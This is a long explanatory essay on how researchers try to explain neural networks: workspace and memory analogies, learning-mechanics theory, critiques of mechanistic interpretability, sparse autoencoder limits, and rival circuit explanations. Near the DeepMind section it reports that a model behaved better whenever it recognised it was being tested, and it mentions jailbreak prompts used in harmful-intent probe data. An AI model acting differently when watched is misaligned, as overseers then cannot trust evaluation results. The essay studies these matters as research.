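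Two cognitive psychologists proposed the "button-pushing explorer" as a comparison for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions, in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation in 2026. The comparison comes from networks that learned to play Atari games. Such a network tries an action, observes what changes, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned points. This method failed in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. The network played far better when researchers also rewarded it for reaching new parts of the game, and from the outside its play then looked like planning.

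The psychologists say today's agents are still explorers of this kind, which need to try many actions before they make progress. The comparison usefully draws attention to what training rewards. But as Lin explains, a deployed model's weights stay fixed, and the results of its actions only become part of its next input. "Adjusting" therefore refers to two different relations, which don't match by Gentner's standard.

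### A layer written as a memory

In the comparison with a key-value store, the resemblance is an equation. A key-value store is a simple database that returns the value filed under a matching key. A softer version measures how well the input matches every key and returns a mixture of all the values, with the best matches counting most. A transformer's wide layer can be written in the same form, leaving out constants:

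- mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ)
- output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here x is the running vector, the key kᵢ holds the weights into unit i, and vᵢ holds the weights out of it. The product x · kᵢ measures how well x matches the key, and mᵢ is the unit's activation.

The equation fits every network layer of this type, including the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network. Both of that network's keys are (1, 1), one with a constant of −1, and its values are 1 and −2. For the input (1, 1), the matches are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Nobody would say this network remembers anything, so fitting the equation shows only that a layer has the form of a memory, not that its keys and values record anything.

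In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) investigated what a language model's feed-forward layers store. They sampled keys from a 16-layer model, found the training texts that matched each key most strongly, and asked people to look for patterns in them. In the lower layers, texts that matched the same key often ended with the same word, while in the higher layers they more often shared a subject, such as television programmes. The values in the higher layers tended to favour words that could plausibly come next.

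These findings support the comparison, but the same study found an important difference. A single input activated hundreds of units in a layer, and the word that the layer as a whole ranked highest was usually not the word that any one of those units ranked highest. The layer's output was a blend of hundreds of units, whereas a database does not normally blend records to answer a query.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested whether a fact has a location inside a model. They changed the weights of one wide layer and made the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer where tests locate a fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. So although a successful edit resembles changing a stored record, it doesn't prove that the fact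 was stored in the edited layer.

The key-value description also held when researchers moved from studying neurons to studying features. A transcoder feature's incoming weights act as a key and its outgoing weights act as a value. A clear example is the feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which matches that pair of digits and contributes "ends in 5". It stores a step in a calculation, though, rather than a fact about the world.

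### A workspace borrowed from the brain

The most thoroughly tested recent comparison draws on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialized processes that mostly work separately. A small part of their information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. People can talk about this information, keep it in mind and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her noticing, but who can describe an image that comes to mind.

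Not all neuroscientists accept the theory, so it is a less secure basis for comparison than a thermostat. But it is useful because it describes a connected system of relations, with consequences that researchers can look for in other systems. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models have a workspace of this kind. They first searched for representations that a model could put into words, and then tested whether these had the other properties of a workspace.

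Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the tokens that the model produces now or later:

- J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

The running vector at layer l is h(l), and the model calculates its token scores from h(final). The researchers average over positions in 1,000 texts because a representation may affect a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Combining J(l) with the model's final scoring step gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

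To test what a direction does, they measured how strongly two directions were present, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. These are some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| If the model has a workspace, its contents should be ... | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| available for report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap soccer for rugby | It reports rugby |
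| open to deliberate control | Ask it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" is the top word in several layers |
| used in reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap spider for ant | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| available to many processes | Swap France for China in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers change to match China |
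| unnecessary for routine tasks | Swap Spanish for French while the model reads a Spanish passage | It names French as the language but continues the passage in Spanish |

The result on report is the least surprising, because the researchers had selected the directions for their effect on words. In a stricter test, they divided the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

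The reasoning result held in 70% of trials on 50 two-step questions. The evidence for availability to many processes is weaker, since swaps like the one from France to China succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle those concepts outside its workspace, or the lens may miss them because it can only find concepts named by a single token.

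Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, suggested further tests while the research was still under way. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several that Anthropic then ran. One adapts a method for studying deliberate control in people. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was told either to name the country the passage implied or to name a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for France from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to. But when told to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. The model therefore needed the representation to hold back the obvious answer, but not to give it.

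Gurnee and colleagues also tested for ignition, the sudden, all-or-none way in which information enters the brain's workspace. They gave the model a blend of two countries' input vectors in place of a country's name. In the early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to those for one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

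They had also worried that 25 active directions was a lot, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

The negative analogy includes a difference that may be essential. The brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals round in loops, while a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, but they suggest that the sequence of layers and the model's use of its own earlier output may partly serve the same function. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clear evidence of the separate, specialized modules that the brain theory includes.

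By Hesse's conditions, the missing loops would be a reason to distrust any inference that depends on such loops. Their absence doesn't undermine the swap results, because the researchers intervened on the model itself rather than inferring its behaviour from the brain's. It matters more for untested predictions. Dehaene and Naccache doubt, for example, that removing the J-space could produce anything like sleep or coma, since a language model has nothing like the brain-stem mechanisms that keep people awake. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

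Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the outside commentators were in contact with the team. Hugging Face's *J-Space* doesn't repeat the main experiments, but it reproduces a small example on an open model, which suggests the lens isn't specific to Claude.

The comparison may also teach neuroscientists something about the brain. Dehaene and Naccache say that their field still only hopes to swap one conscious thought for another, whereas Gurnee and colleagues could do the equivalent hundreds of times in a model. Because of the original theory, Dehaene and Naccache expected special workspace neurons, but the model's workspace consists of directions spread over ordinary units. They now want to know whether the prefrontal cortex uses a similar code.

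## The case for explaining the machine as a whole

Explanations by parts and by comparison are both meant to describe what happens inside a trained network. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to explain, or at least the wrong place to begin. Theorists of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) would explain a network by how it came to be. Other critics would look for reliable patterns in a machine's behavior before proposing a mechanism. Some philosophers of cognitive science think the parts of certain systems affect each other too strongly to have separate functions.

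Suppose a language model usually gets 36 + 59 right, but this time it answers 98, and the user wants to know why.

### The recipe instead of the result

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its knowledge of those objects is spread over millions of weights. People can read the code but not the weights, so it may make more sense to understand the network through the code that produces it. The brain's rules of development and learning may likewise be far simpler than the connections they produce.

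Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in detail in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They start from four things that engineers know exactly: the network's architecture, the training data, the measure of error, and the rule for correcting the weights. Nothing about the process is hidden, so in their view the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. They hope for a theory, which they call learning mechanics, similar to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without following any single molecule.

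One thing such a theory explains is the order in which a network learns. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output, and leave out the step that replaces negative sums with zero. If the two weights are a and b, the output is abx. Suppose the training examples call for an output of sx. With very small corrections, and inputs whose average square is 1, the weights change like this:

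- rate of change of a = b(s − ab)
- rate of change of b = a(s − ab)

If b stayed at 1, a would move quickly towards s and then slow down. When both weights can change, they behave differently. Near zero, each weight's correction is multiplied by the other tiny weight, so for a while almost nothing happens. Then each weight's growth speeds up the other's, until ab is close to s. The table compares a strong link between input and output (s = 3) with a weak one (s = 1), each learned by its own pair of weights and each starting with ab at 0.001:

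| Time | Strong link learned | Weak link learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

Without a hidden layer, the network would learn both links at the same pace, reaching 63% of each at time 1. Simon and colleagues credit the general result to Saxe and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that larger networks of this simplified kind learn patterns one after another, starting with the strongest. The proof needs special assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody has an equally exact theory of them.

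This explanation doesn't assign a function to any individual part. The weights a and b are interchangeable, and only their product matters. Yet the explanation predicts, before training starts, which pattern the network will learn first and that it will learn each pattern slowly at first and then quickly. A complete list of the features in the finished network would not show which pattern it learned first.

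Another regularity appears in realistic networks. The error can be pictured as a landscape whose height depends on the weights. If one weight is a distance d from the bottom of a valley with curvature c, a correction with step size η moves it by ηcd towards the bottom, which leaves it at (1 − ηc)d. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 18, that is −0.8d, so the weight overshoots but ends up closer. With a curvature of 22, it is −1.2d, and every step takes the weight further away. This happens whenever the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

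Experimenters trained three architectures on small images, using the whole training set for every update to the weights. In each, the sharpest curvature of the loss landscape around the current weights rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed there. Theorists can explain why it stays there. Real valleys are not perfect parabolas, and the growing swings push the weights towards flatter ground. Theorists can't yet explain why the curvature rises, except in simplified networks. Someone who knows only the step size can still predict where the curvature will settle, but they couldn't get that number from a list of the network's circuits.

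Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that the architecture sometimes matters less than one would expect. Two image generators, one a transformer and the other with a quite different layout, produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. If the training data largely determine the pictures, an account of only one generator's parts doesn't explain why the other's pictures are so similar.

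None of this explains why the model answered 98. Learning mechanics mostly describes averages over many weights and examples, and its own proponents say it will be too low-level to settle questions about meaning. They expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. A mechanist can add that the training recipe doesn't determine the mechanism. The instruction to predict the next token doesn't imply how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, so researchers had to look inside the model to find out.

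But they then turned to training to explain why the model describes the school method, which it doesn't use. Grokking also requires both kinds of explanation. A researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had apparently spent a long time memorising its examples before it abruptly began to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's internal complexity usually falls during this change, as if it were replacing many memorised cases with something more compact. Studying only the finished network would miss the change, and the error curve alone doesn't show what replaced the memorised cases.

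### Patterns before mechanisms

Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants, counted their offspring and found regular proportions. He described these with "factors" that parents pass on, but did not say how. Charles Darwin also left the mechanism of inheritance for later, and his eventual guess was wrong. This did no harm to his theory of evolution, which relied only on the fact that offspring vary and resemble their parents.

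Sadi Carnot published a general theory of heat engines in 1824, based on the idea that heat is a substance whose quantity never changes. Rudolf Clausius thought that an engine uses up heat when it does work, so he kept only the parts of Carnot's theory that did not depend on heat being such a substance.

When people propose a mechanism too early, they tend to borrow one that is popular at the time. European writers explained tiredness first as a loss of bodily fluids, later by the state of the body's fibres, then as spent energy, and more recently in terms of messages and disconnection. The students who explained MagicApp by its sensors similarly borrowed from the technology they knew.

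A bad mechanism can still draw attention to a real pattern. Chemists once said that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's explanation, that they combine with oxygen, was much better, but his followers also discarded what phlogiston had got right: a fuel loses something when it burns, which we now call chemical energy. Critics draw on such cases to argue for writing down the pattern separately, so that it isn't discarded along with a failed mechanism.

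Neural networks have patterns of this sort. Within a family of architectures, the error on new data falls as a power law in computation, training data and network size. If ten times the computation cuts the error by a tenth, the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by a tenth. Engineers use these scaling laws to decide how to allocate computation. But Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict how steeply the error will fall, so engineers are in much the same position as Mendel. They couldn't use an account of one network's circuits to predict how well a network ten times larger would perform.

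Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, and doubt that the search for mechanisms will ever produce worthwhile results. They argue that networks are complex systems, in which very many components interact weakly and the whole behaves in ways that no component does. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They think people who study networks should likewise start with large-scale patterns.

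Another argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying one ability of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found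 worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

This seems too harsh. Saliency maps don't divide a network into parts, so their failure is weak evidence against explanations that do. The essay also doesn't discuss the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had published two months earlier, and it predates the swaps between concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the BERT and DeepMind cases are awkward for mechanists, because in both an explanation that looked right failed when the inputs changed modestly.

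The argument about length proves less than it appears to. The principle of a telephone directory fits in a sentence, but the directory is long because it has so many entries. A model may likewise combine a short method with an enormous store of facts. Mechanists can also explain one ability at a time, as in the account of 36 + 59, which fits on a page. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a simplified graph leaves out the weak influences that might decide such a case.

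Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on himself. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. In its favour, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation matters more than the individual components. A mechanist can partly answer that each layer of a transformer adds its result to the running vector, so removing one leaves many of the other contributions in place.

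The disagreement is also narrower than the essay implies. Most mechanists gave up on single neurons too, and the features they study are patterns across many neurons. Meteorologists divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each affects its neighbours, so the weather example supports using larger parts rather than abandoning parts altogether.

Someone who studies behaviour first would test the model that answered 98 on thousands of sums. They might find that it goes wrong mainly when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and could then warn users about such sums without knowing what happens inside the network. This is useful, but it measures how often the model fails without explaining why it answered 98. Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive whose call for more interpretability research the essay opposes, points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable. An error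 rate would hardly satisfy a person who wants to know the reason for a decision about them.

Mendel's pattern, that plants inherit different traits independently, fails for traits whose genes lie close together on a chromosome. Biologists could predict which traits would break the pattern only after they knew where the genes were. This is the mechanists' best reply to people who want to stay with patterns, although somebody who knows the pattern first will at least notice the exceptions.

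### Two people and one rhythm

*After the Philosophy of Mind* (Chemero and Silberstein, 2008) describes an experiment by Oullier and colleagues in which two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down at a comfortable speed. With their eyes closed, they moved out of step. When they opened their eyes, their movements synchronised without instruction, and when they closed their eyes again, their movements drifted apart.

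A mechanist would want to follow the light from one person's finger to the other's retina, brain and muscles. A dynamical explanation leaves all of this out. It picks a few quantities and gives equations for how they change together. A simple pair of equations for the two fingers, with numbers invented for illustration, is:

- speed of A = 1.0 + k sin(B − A)
- speed of B = 1.2 + k sin(A − B)

Here A and B are the positions of the two fingers in their up-and-down cycles, measured as angles. The speeds are in cycles per second, and k is how strongly the sight of the other finger affects each person. With eyes closed, k is 0, so B gains a full cycle on A every five seconds. With eyes open, let k be 0.2. B now pulls ahead only until it leads by 30 degrees. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so A speeds up by 0.1 and B slows down by 0.1. Both then move at 1.1 cycles per second, and the lead stays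 the same.

Neither person moves at 1.1 cycles per second alone, and we can't find the 30-degree lead by studying them separately. The equations also predict that the two can synchronise only if their comfortable speeds differ by no more than 2k, which is 0.4 here, so people who prefer 1.0 and 1.5 would never settle into a common rhythm. The same prediction applies to pendulums or any other pair of things that affect each other in this way, whereas even a complete description of eyes and muscles doesn't extend to pendulums.

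Chemero and Silberstein take from the roboticist Randall Beer the idea that an animal and its surroundings can form one such system, which people divide only for convenience. A conversation with a chatbot is similar because each side's next message depends on what the other has just written. If the two gradually persuade each other of a strange belief, the cause may not lie in the network alone. But anyone writing equations for this would first have to find a quantity in the text as simple as the position of a finger.

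Their objection to dividing systems into parts rests on nonlinearity. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and we can analyse the system piece by piece and add up the results. In a strongly nonlinear system, they say, the components can be so closely correlated that nobody can describe one without referring to the whole. They cite evidence of large-scale synchrony in the brain, which suggests that division may fail there, but they call the question open.

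Some nonlinear machines can still be explained by their parts. The exclusive-or network gives 1 for the inputs 1 and 0 but 0 for the doubled inputs 2 and 0, so it is nonlinear by this definition. We can still say what each hidden unit does because h₁ and h₂, unlike the two people, don't affect each other. A transformer is somewhere in between. While it processes a token, no later layer can influence an earlier one, which makes it easier to divide into parts than a brain. But it also takes its own output as input, so an early word in a long answer can affect everything that follows.

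Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies to Chemero and Silberstein. He thinks they have refuted only atomism, the view that we can state each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system. A part's function may instead change with the context, which may include what other parts are doing. Scientists can still say what each part does in a given context. This fits attention heads, whose roles vary from one behaviour to another. But the explanation then has to include the contexts, and a language model may have too many for anyone to list.

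Mechanists also suspect that dynamical models describe systems without explaining them. Chemero and Silberstein hold that a model explains a system if it fits observations and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Gervais calls doubt about this claim the "mere description" worry. The worry arises because an equation with enough adjustable parameters can fit any set of data.

The best-known dynamical model does more than fit data. It concerns one person who moves both index fingers from side to side, either in parallel, like windscreen wipers, or as mirror images of each other. People can do both slowly, but at high speed only the mirror movement lasts. In the model, the fingers settle where this quantity has a valley:

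- V = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

The angle φ is 0 for mirror movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement, and the ratio b/a falls as the speed rises. Both positions are valleys at first, but the one at 180 degrees disappears once b/a drops below 1/4. The equation therefore predicts that the fingers will switch suddenly at a particular speed and won't return to parallel movement when they slow down, since they are already in a valley. Nobody would expect that from a list of the muscles involved. Zednik's *Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (2011) uses this model to challenge the received view that dynamical explanations follow from general laws and are not mechanistic.

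Chemero and Silberstein accept that one system can have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation, at different levels of abstraction. They also report Bechtel's rule of thumb that a system will resist mechanistic explanation if its parts all do the same kind of thing, or if its behaviour comes mainly from nonlinear interactions. An untrained network fits the first description well, because its units differ only in their random weights. Researchers can investigate whether a trained network still does.

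A dynamical explanation is the least help in understanding why the model answered 98. The equations for the fingers predict a steady lead, but they don't explain why one person twitched at a particular moment. A network has exact equations for every step, and running them on the same prompt with the same random choices will produce 98 again. But that is just running the model, which repeats an answer the user already had without explaining it.

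## Whether a trained network has parts to find

Explaining a trained network by its parts makes sense only if training gave separate functions to some of its units, or to some patterns across many units. Critics raise two doubts. The features and circuits that researchers report may be products of the search method and match nothing in the network. Or they may be real, but thousands of rival parts may be real too, in which case nobody can say which division of the network is right.

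### Features that split and merge

The first doubt arises because researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the set of features it learns. If a network had a fixed set of features, a larger dictionary should contain all those in a smaller one, plus any the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They compared eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

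Some of their results are consistent with the network having a fixed set of features. The dictionary of 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", which the dictionary of 768 lacks, and 657 features in the larger dictionary have no close match in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to make its reconstruction of the activations more accurate, so they captured something it had missed.

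Other features changed as the dictionary grew. One responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as plain text. In a larger dictionary it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting isn't very troubling, since a mechanic can also treat a valve as one part or as a disc, a spindle and a washer.

Merging, where a single feature stands for a combination of others, is worse. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features covers them all, and a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates only one. The autoencoder's training penalises active features, so it favours the dictionary of nine, even if nothing in the network represents blue squares in particular.

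To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein became a mixture that included science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the simpler directions, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original ones, so these mixtures may leave out a good deal.

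Even very large dictionaries leave some of the network's activity unexplained:

| Features in the dictionary | Active at once, on average | Error in the rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 40 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many features as the smallest and 58% less error. The last doubling, from 49,152 features, reduced the error by only 6%. But GPT-2 predicts text almost as well from the largest dictionary's copy of the layer's activations as from the originals. Setting the activations to zero ruins its predictions, and using the copy instead avoids 98% of that damage.

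But an autoencoder can copy its input fairly accurately without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading types found only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were good enough for the practical job of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They used the activations of a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples and needs no list of features. They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should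 be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, extra text meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something like repeat it in capitals. The test prompts used jailbreaks and harmless tasks of this kind that were not in the training prompts.

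The linear probe scored above 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A classifier that used the single best feature couldn't fit its training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half of this gap.

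Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the network may have no simple set of concepts that adds up to "harmful intent", or that it has them but the autoencoder failed to find them. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a complete and correct list of features might not have performed best in this experiment. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, not whether the features are real.

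He seems right about the contest, but the team made another measurement that bears more directly on the features. They trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the autoencoder's copy. The second scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, so the features had lost some of the information about harmful intent in the original activations. A member of the team also replied to Marks that the experiment was only one reason for the change of mind, along with failures on other tasks and known faults in the features.

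The features did help the team find one flaw in its data. A feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions, and the team corrected the data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

The DeepMind team cut back its research on autoencoders and, by the end of 2025, no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its post explaining the change, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a concrete task and trying the simplest methods first.

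Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers at Anthropic found and subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple change had worked better than more complex methods.

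None of this required dividing the network into parts, which is good evidence that people can do useful work without doing so, but weaker evidence that the network has no parts to find. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself acknowledges that more ambitious goals might succeed with more time and investment.

### Removing a part that has a backup

Removing a part of a trained network to see what breaks can mislead as a test of whether the part exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly made up for the loss of attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input. The later layers compute something different because the running vector that reaches them has changed. The network isn't relearning anything, since its weights stay fixed during the experiment.

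Hu and colleagues compare this with research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The brief silencing also disturbs other regions, so it exaggerates how much the song depends on the silenced one. Compensation in a network instead makes a head look less important than it is.

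Units can also look more important than they are. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three hidden units, in which the output is the first minus the second plus the third. For an input of 3, every unit has the value 3, so the output is 3. Removing the first unit changes the output to 0, and removing the second changes it to 6, so both seem essential. But removing both leaves the output at 3.

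A network that compensates when part of it is silenced may still have distinct parts. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers silenced a motor area in mice that were preparing to move. When they silenced it on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Together, the results suggest that the two sides are partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other. Researchers could not have learned this by silencing only one side.

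Testing combinations of parts is difficult because their number grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads for one task, working out who receives something in a sentence, and those 14 alone gave 16,384 combinations.

### Evidence that some parts are real

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, but several accounts of what it does may all predict some change. Evidence about its role therefore has to come from a prediction that follows from only one of those accounts.

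Swapping addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this standard. The swap changed the model's predicted year for a journal from 1995 to 1998, which is the wrong answer that the explanation implies. An arbitrary wrong year would have shown only that the feature was relevant, but a feature invented by the method would be unlikely to produce the implied one. This result supports particular features in particular prompts, and there could still be a large part of the network that nobody can explain.

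Since 2025, some researchers have looked for parts in the weights instead of the activations. Activations show what a network computes only for the texts it has been run on, whereas the network uses the same weights for every text. Methods such as APD, SPD and L3D rewrite the weights as a combination of learned components, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) continues this work.

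Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, explain that the motive for looking for components is that a component may have a recognisable function even when no single weight has one. They also point out that the components, like the features autoencoders find, may reflect the pressures used to find them rather than the network's own computation.

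Their own experiment dealt with single weights. For each weight they tested, they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write a short program that describes those places.
3. Restore the weight only in the places that the program picks out, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only in all the other places, and measure again.

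A weight passed if, reliably and on new texts, the third step repaired at least 75% of the damage and the fourth repaired at most 25%. The program also had to pick out no more than half of the text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, 0.4% of the weights passed, compared with 1.5% in a small ordinary model trained on simple stories.

Single weights are therefore poor candidates for the parts of an ordinary network. We would expect this if each part were spread over many weights, but also if the network had no parts, so it isn't yet evidence for weight decomposition. To provide that evidence, researchers will have to show that the learned components pass tests like the one with the journal's year.

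### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined the second doubt, about rival parts. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits, and they looked for explanations in two ways.

First, they tried every way of deleting units and connections, and kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read the units of each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", whose values always match the units' activations. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

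Second, they started with two designs for building exclusive-or from simpler gates. For each design, they searched for groups of units that could hold the values of its gates, and tested each group by copying activations from one input to another. They found 159 placements of the gates that passed perfectly, including some for each design. This brought the total to 45,702 explanations, most of which contradict each other.

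The first test was lenient because a circuit can give the right answers by itself even if it doesn't produce them in the complete network. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed the same kind of test as the features for Texas and California.

Two accounts can both pass because they may cut up the same activations differently. The exclusive-or network with the hidden units h₁ and h₂ shows how:

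- According to the familiar account, h₁ counts the inputs that are on and h₂ detects when both are. The output unit works out the answer as h₁ − 2h₂.
- According to a rival account, the hidden layer's first part is the whole quantity h₁ − 2h₂, which is already the answer, and the output unit only copies it. The second part is h₂, which is left over and has no effect.

We can test both on the input (1, 1), where h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. We copy one part at a time from the input (0, 1), where h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1, and hold the account's other part fixed:

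| Account | Part copied | New h₁ and h₂ | Output the account predicts | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | the count | 1 and 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| Familiar | the detector | 2 and 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Rival | the answer | 3 and 1 | 1, as copied | 1 |
| Rival | the leftover | 0 and 0 | 0, unchanged | 0 |

Both accounts also work for every other pair of inputs, because the rival only regroups the terms of the same formula. They differ on which step computes the answer. The rival sets h₁ to 3, which no input produces, but we can't reject it for that, because the familiar account also creates combinations that no input produces.

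A better defence of the familiar account is that the network computes h₁ and h₂ in separate units. However, this defence concerns how the network produces the two numbers, and copying tests only their later effects. It also helps less with a transformer's running vector, where no entry belongs to a single unit.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of readings from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from the second rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

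Large models might be less ambiguous because they have to do many things at once. In the same experiments, training one network on several gates reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

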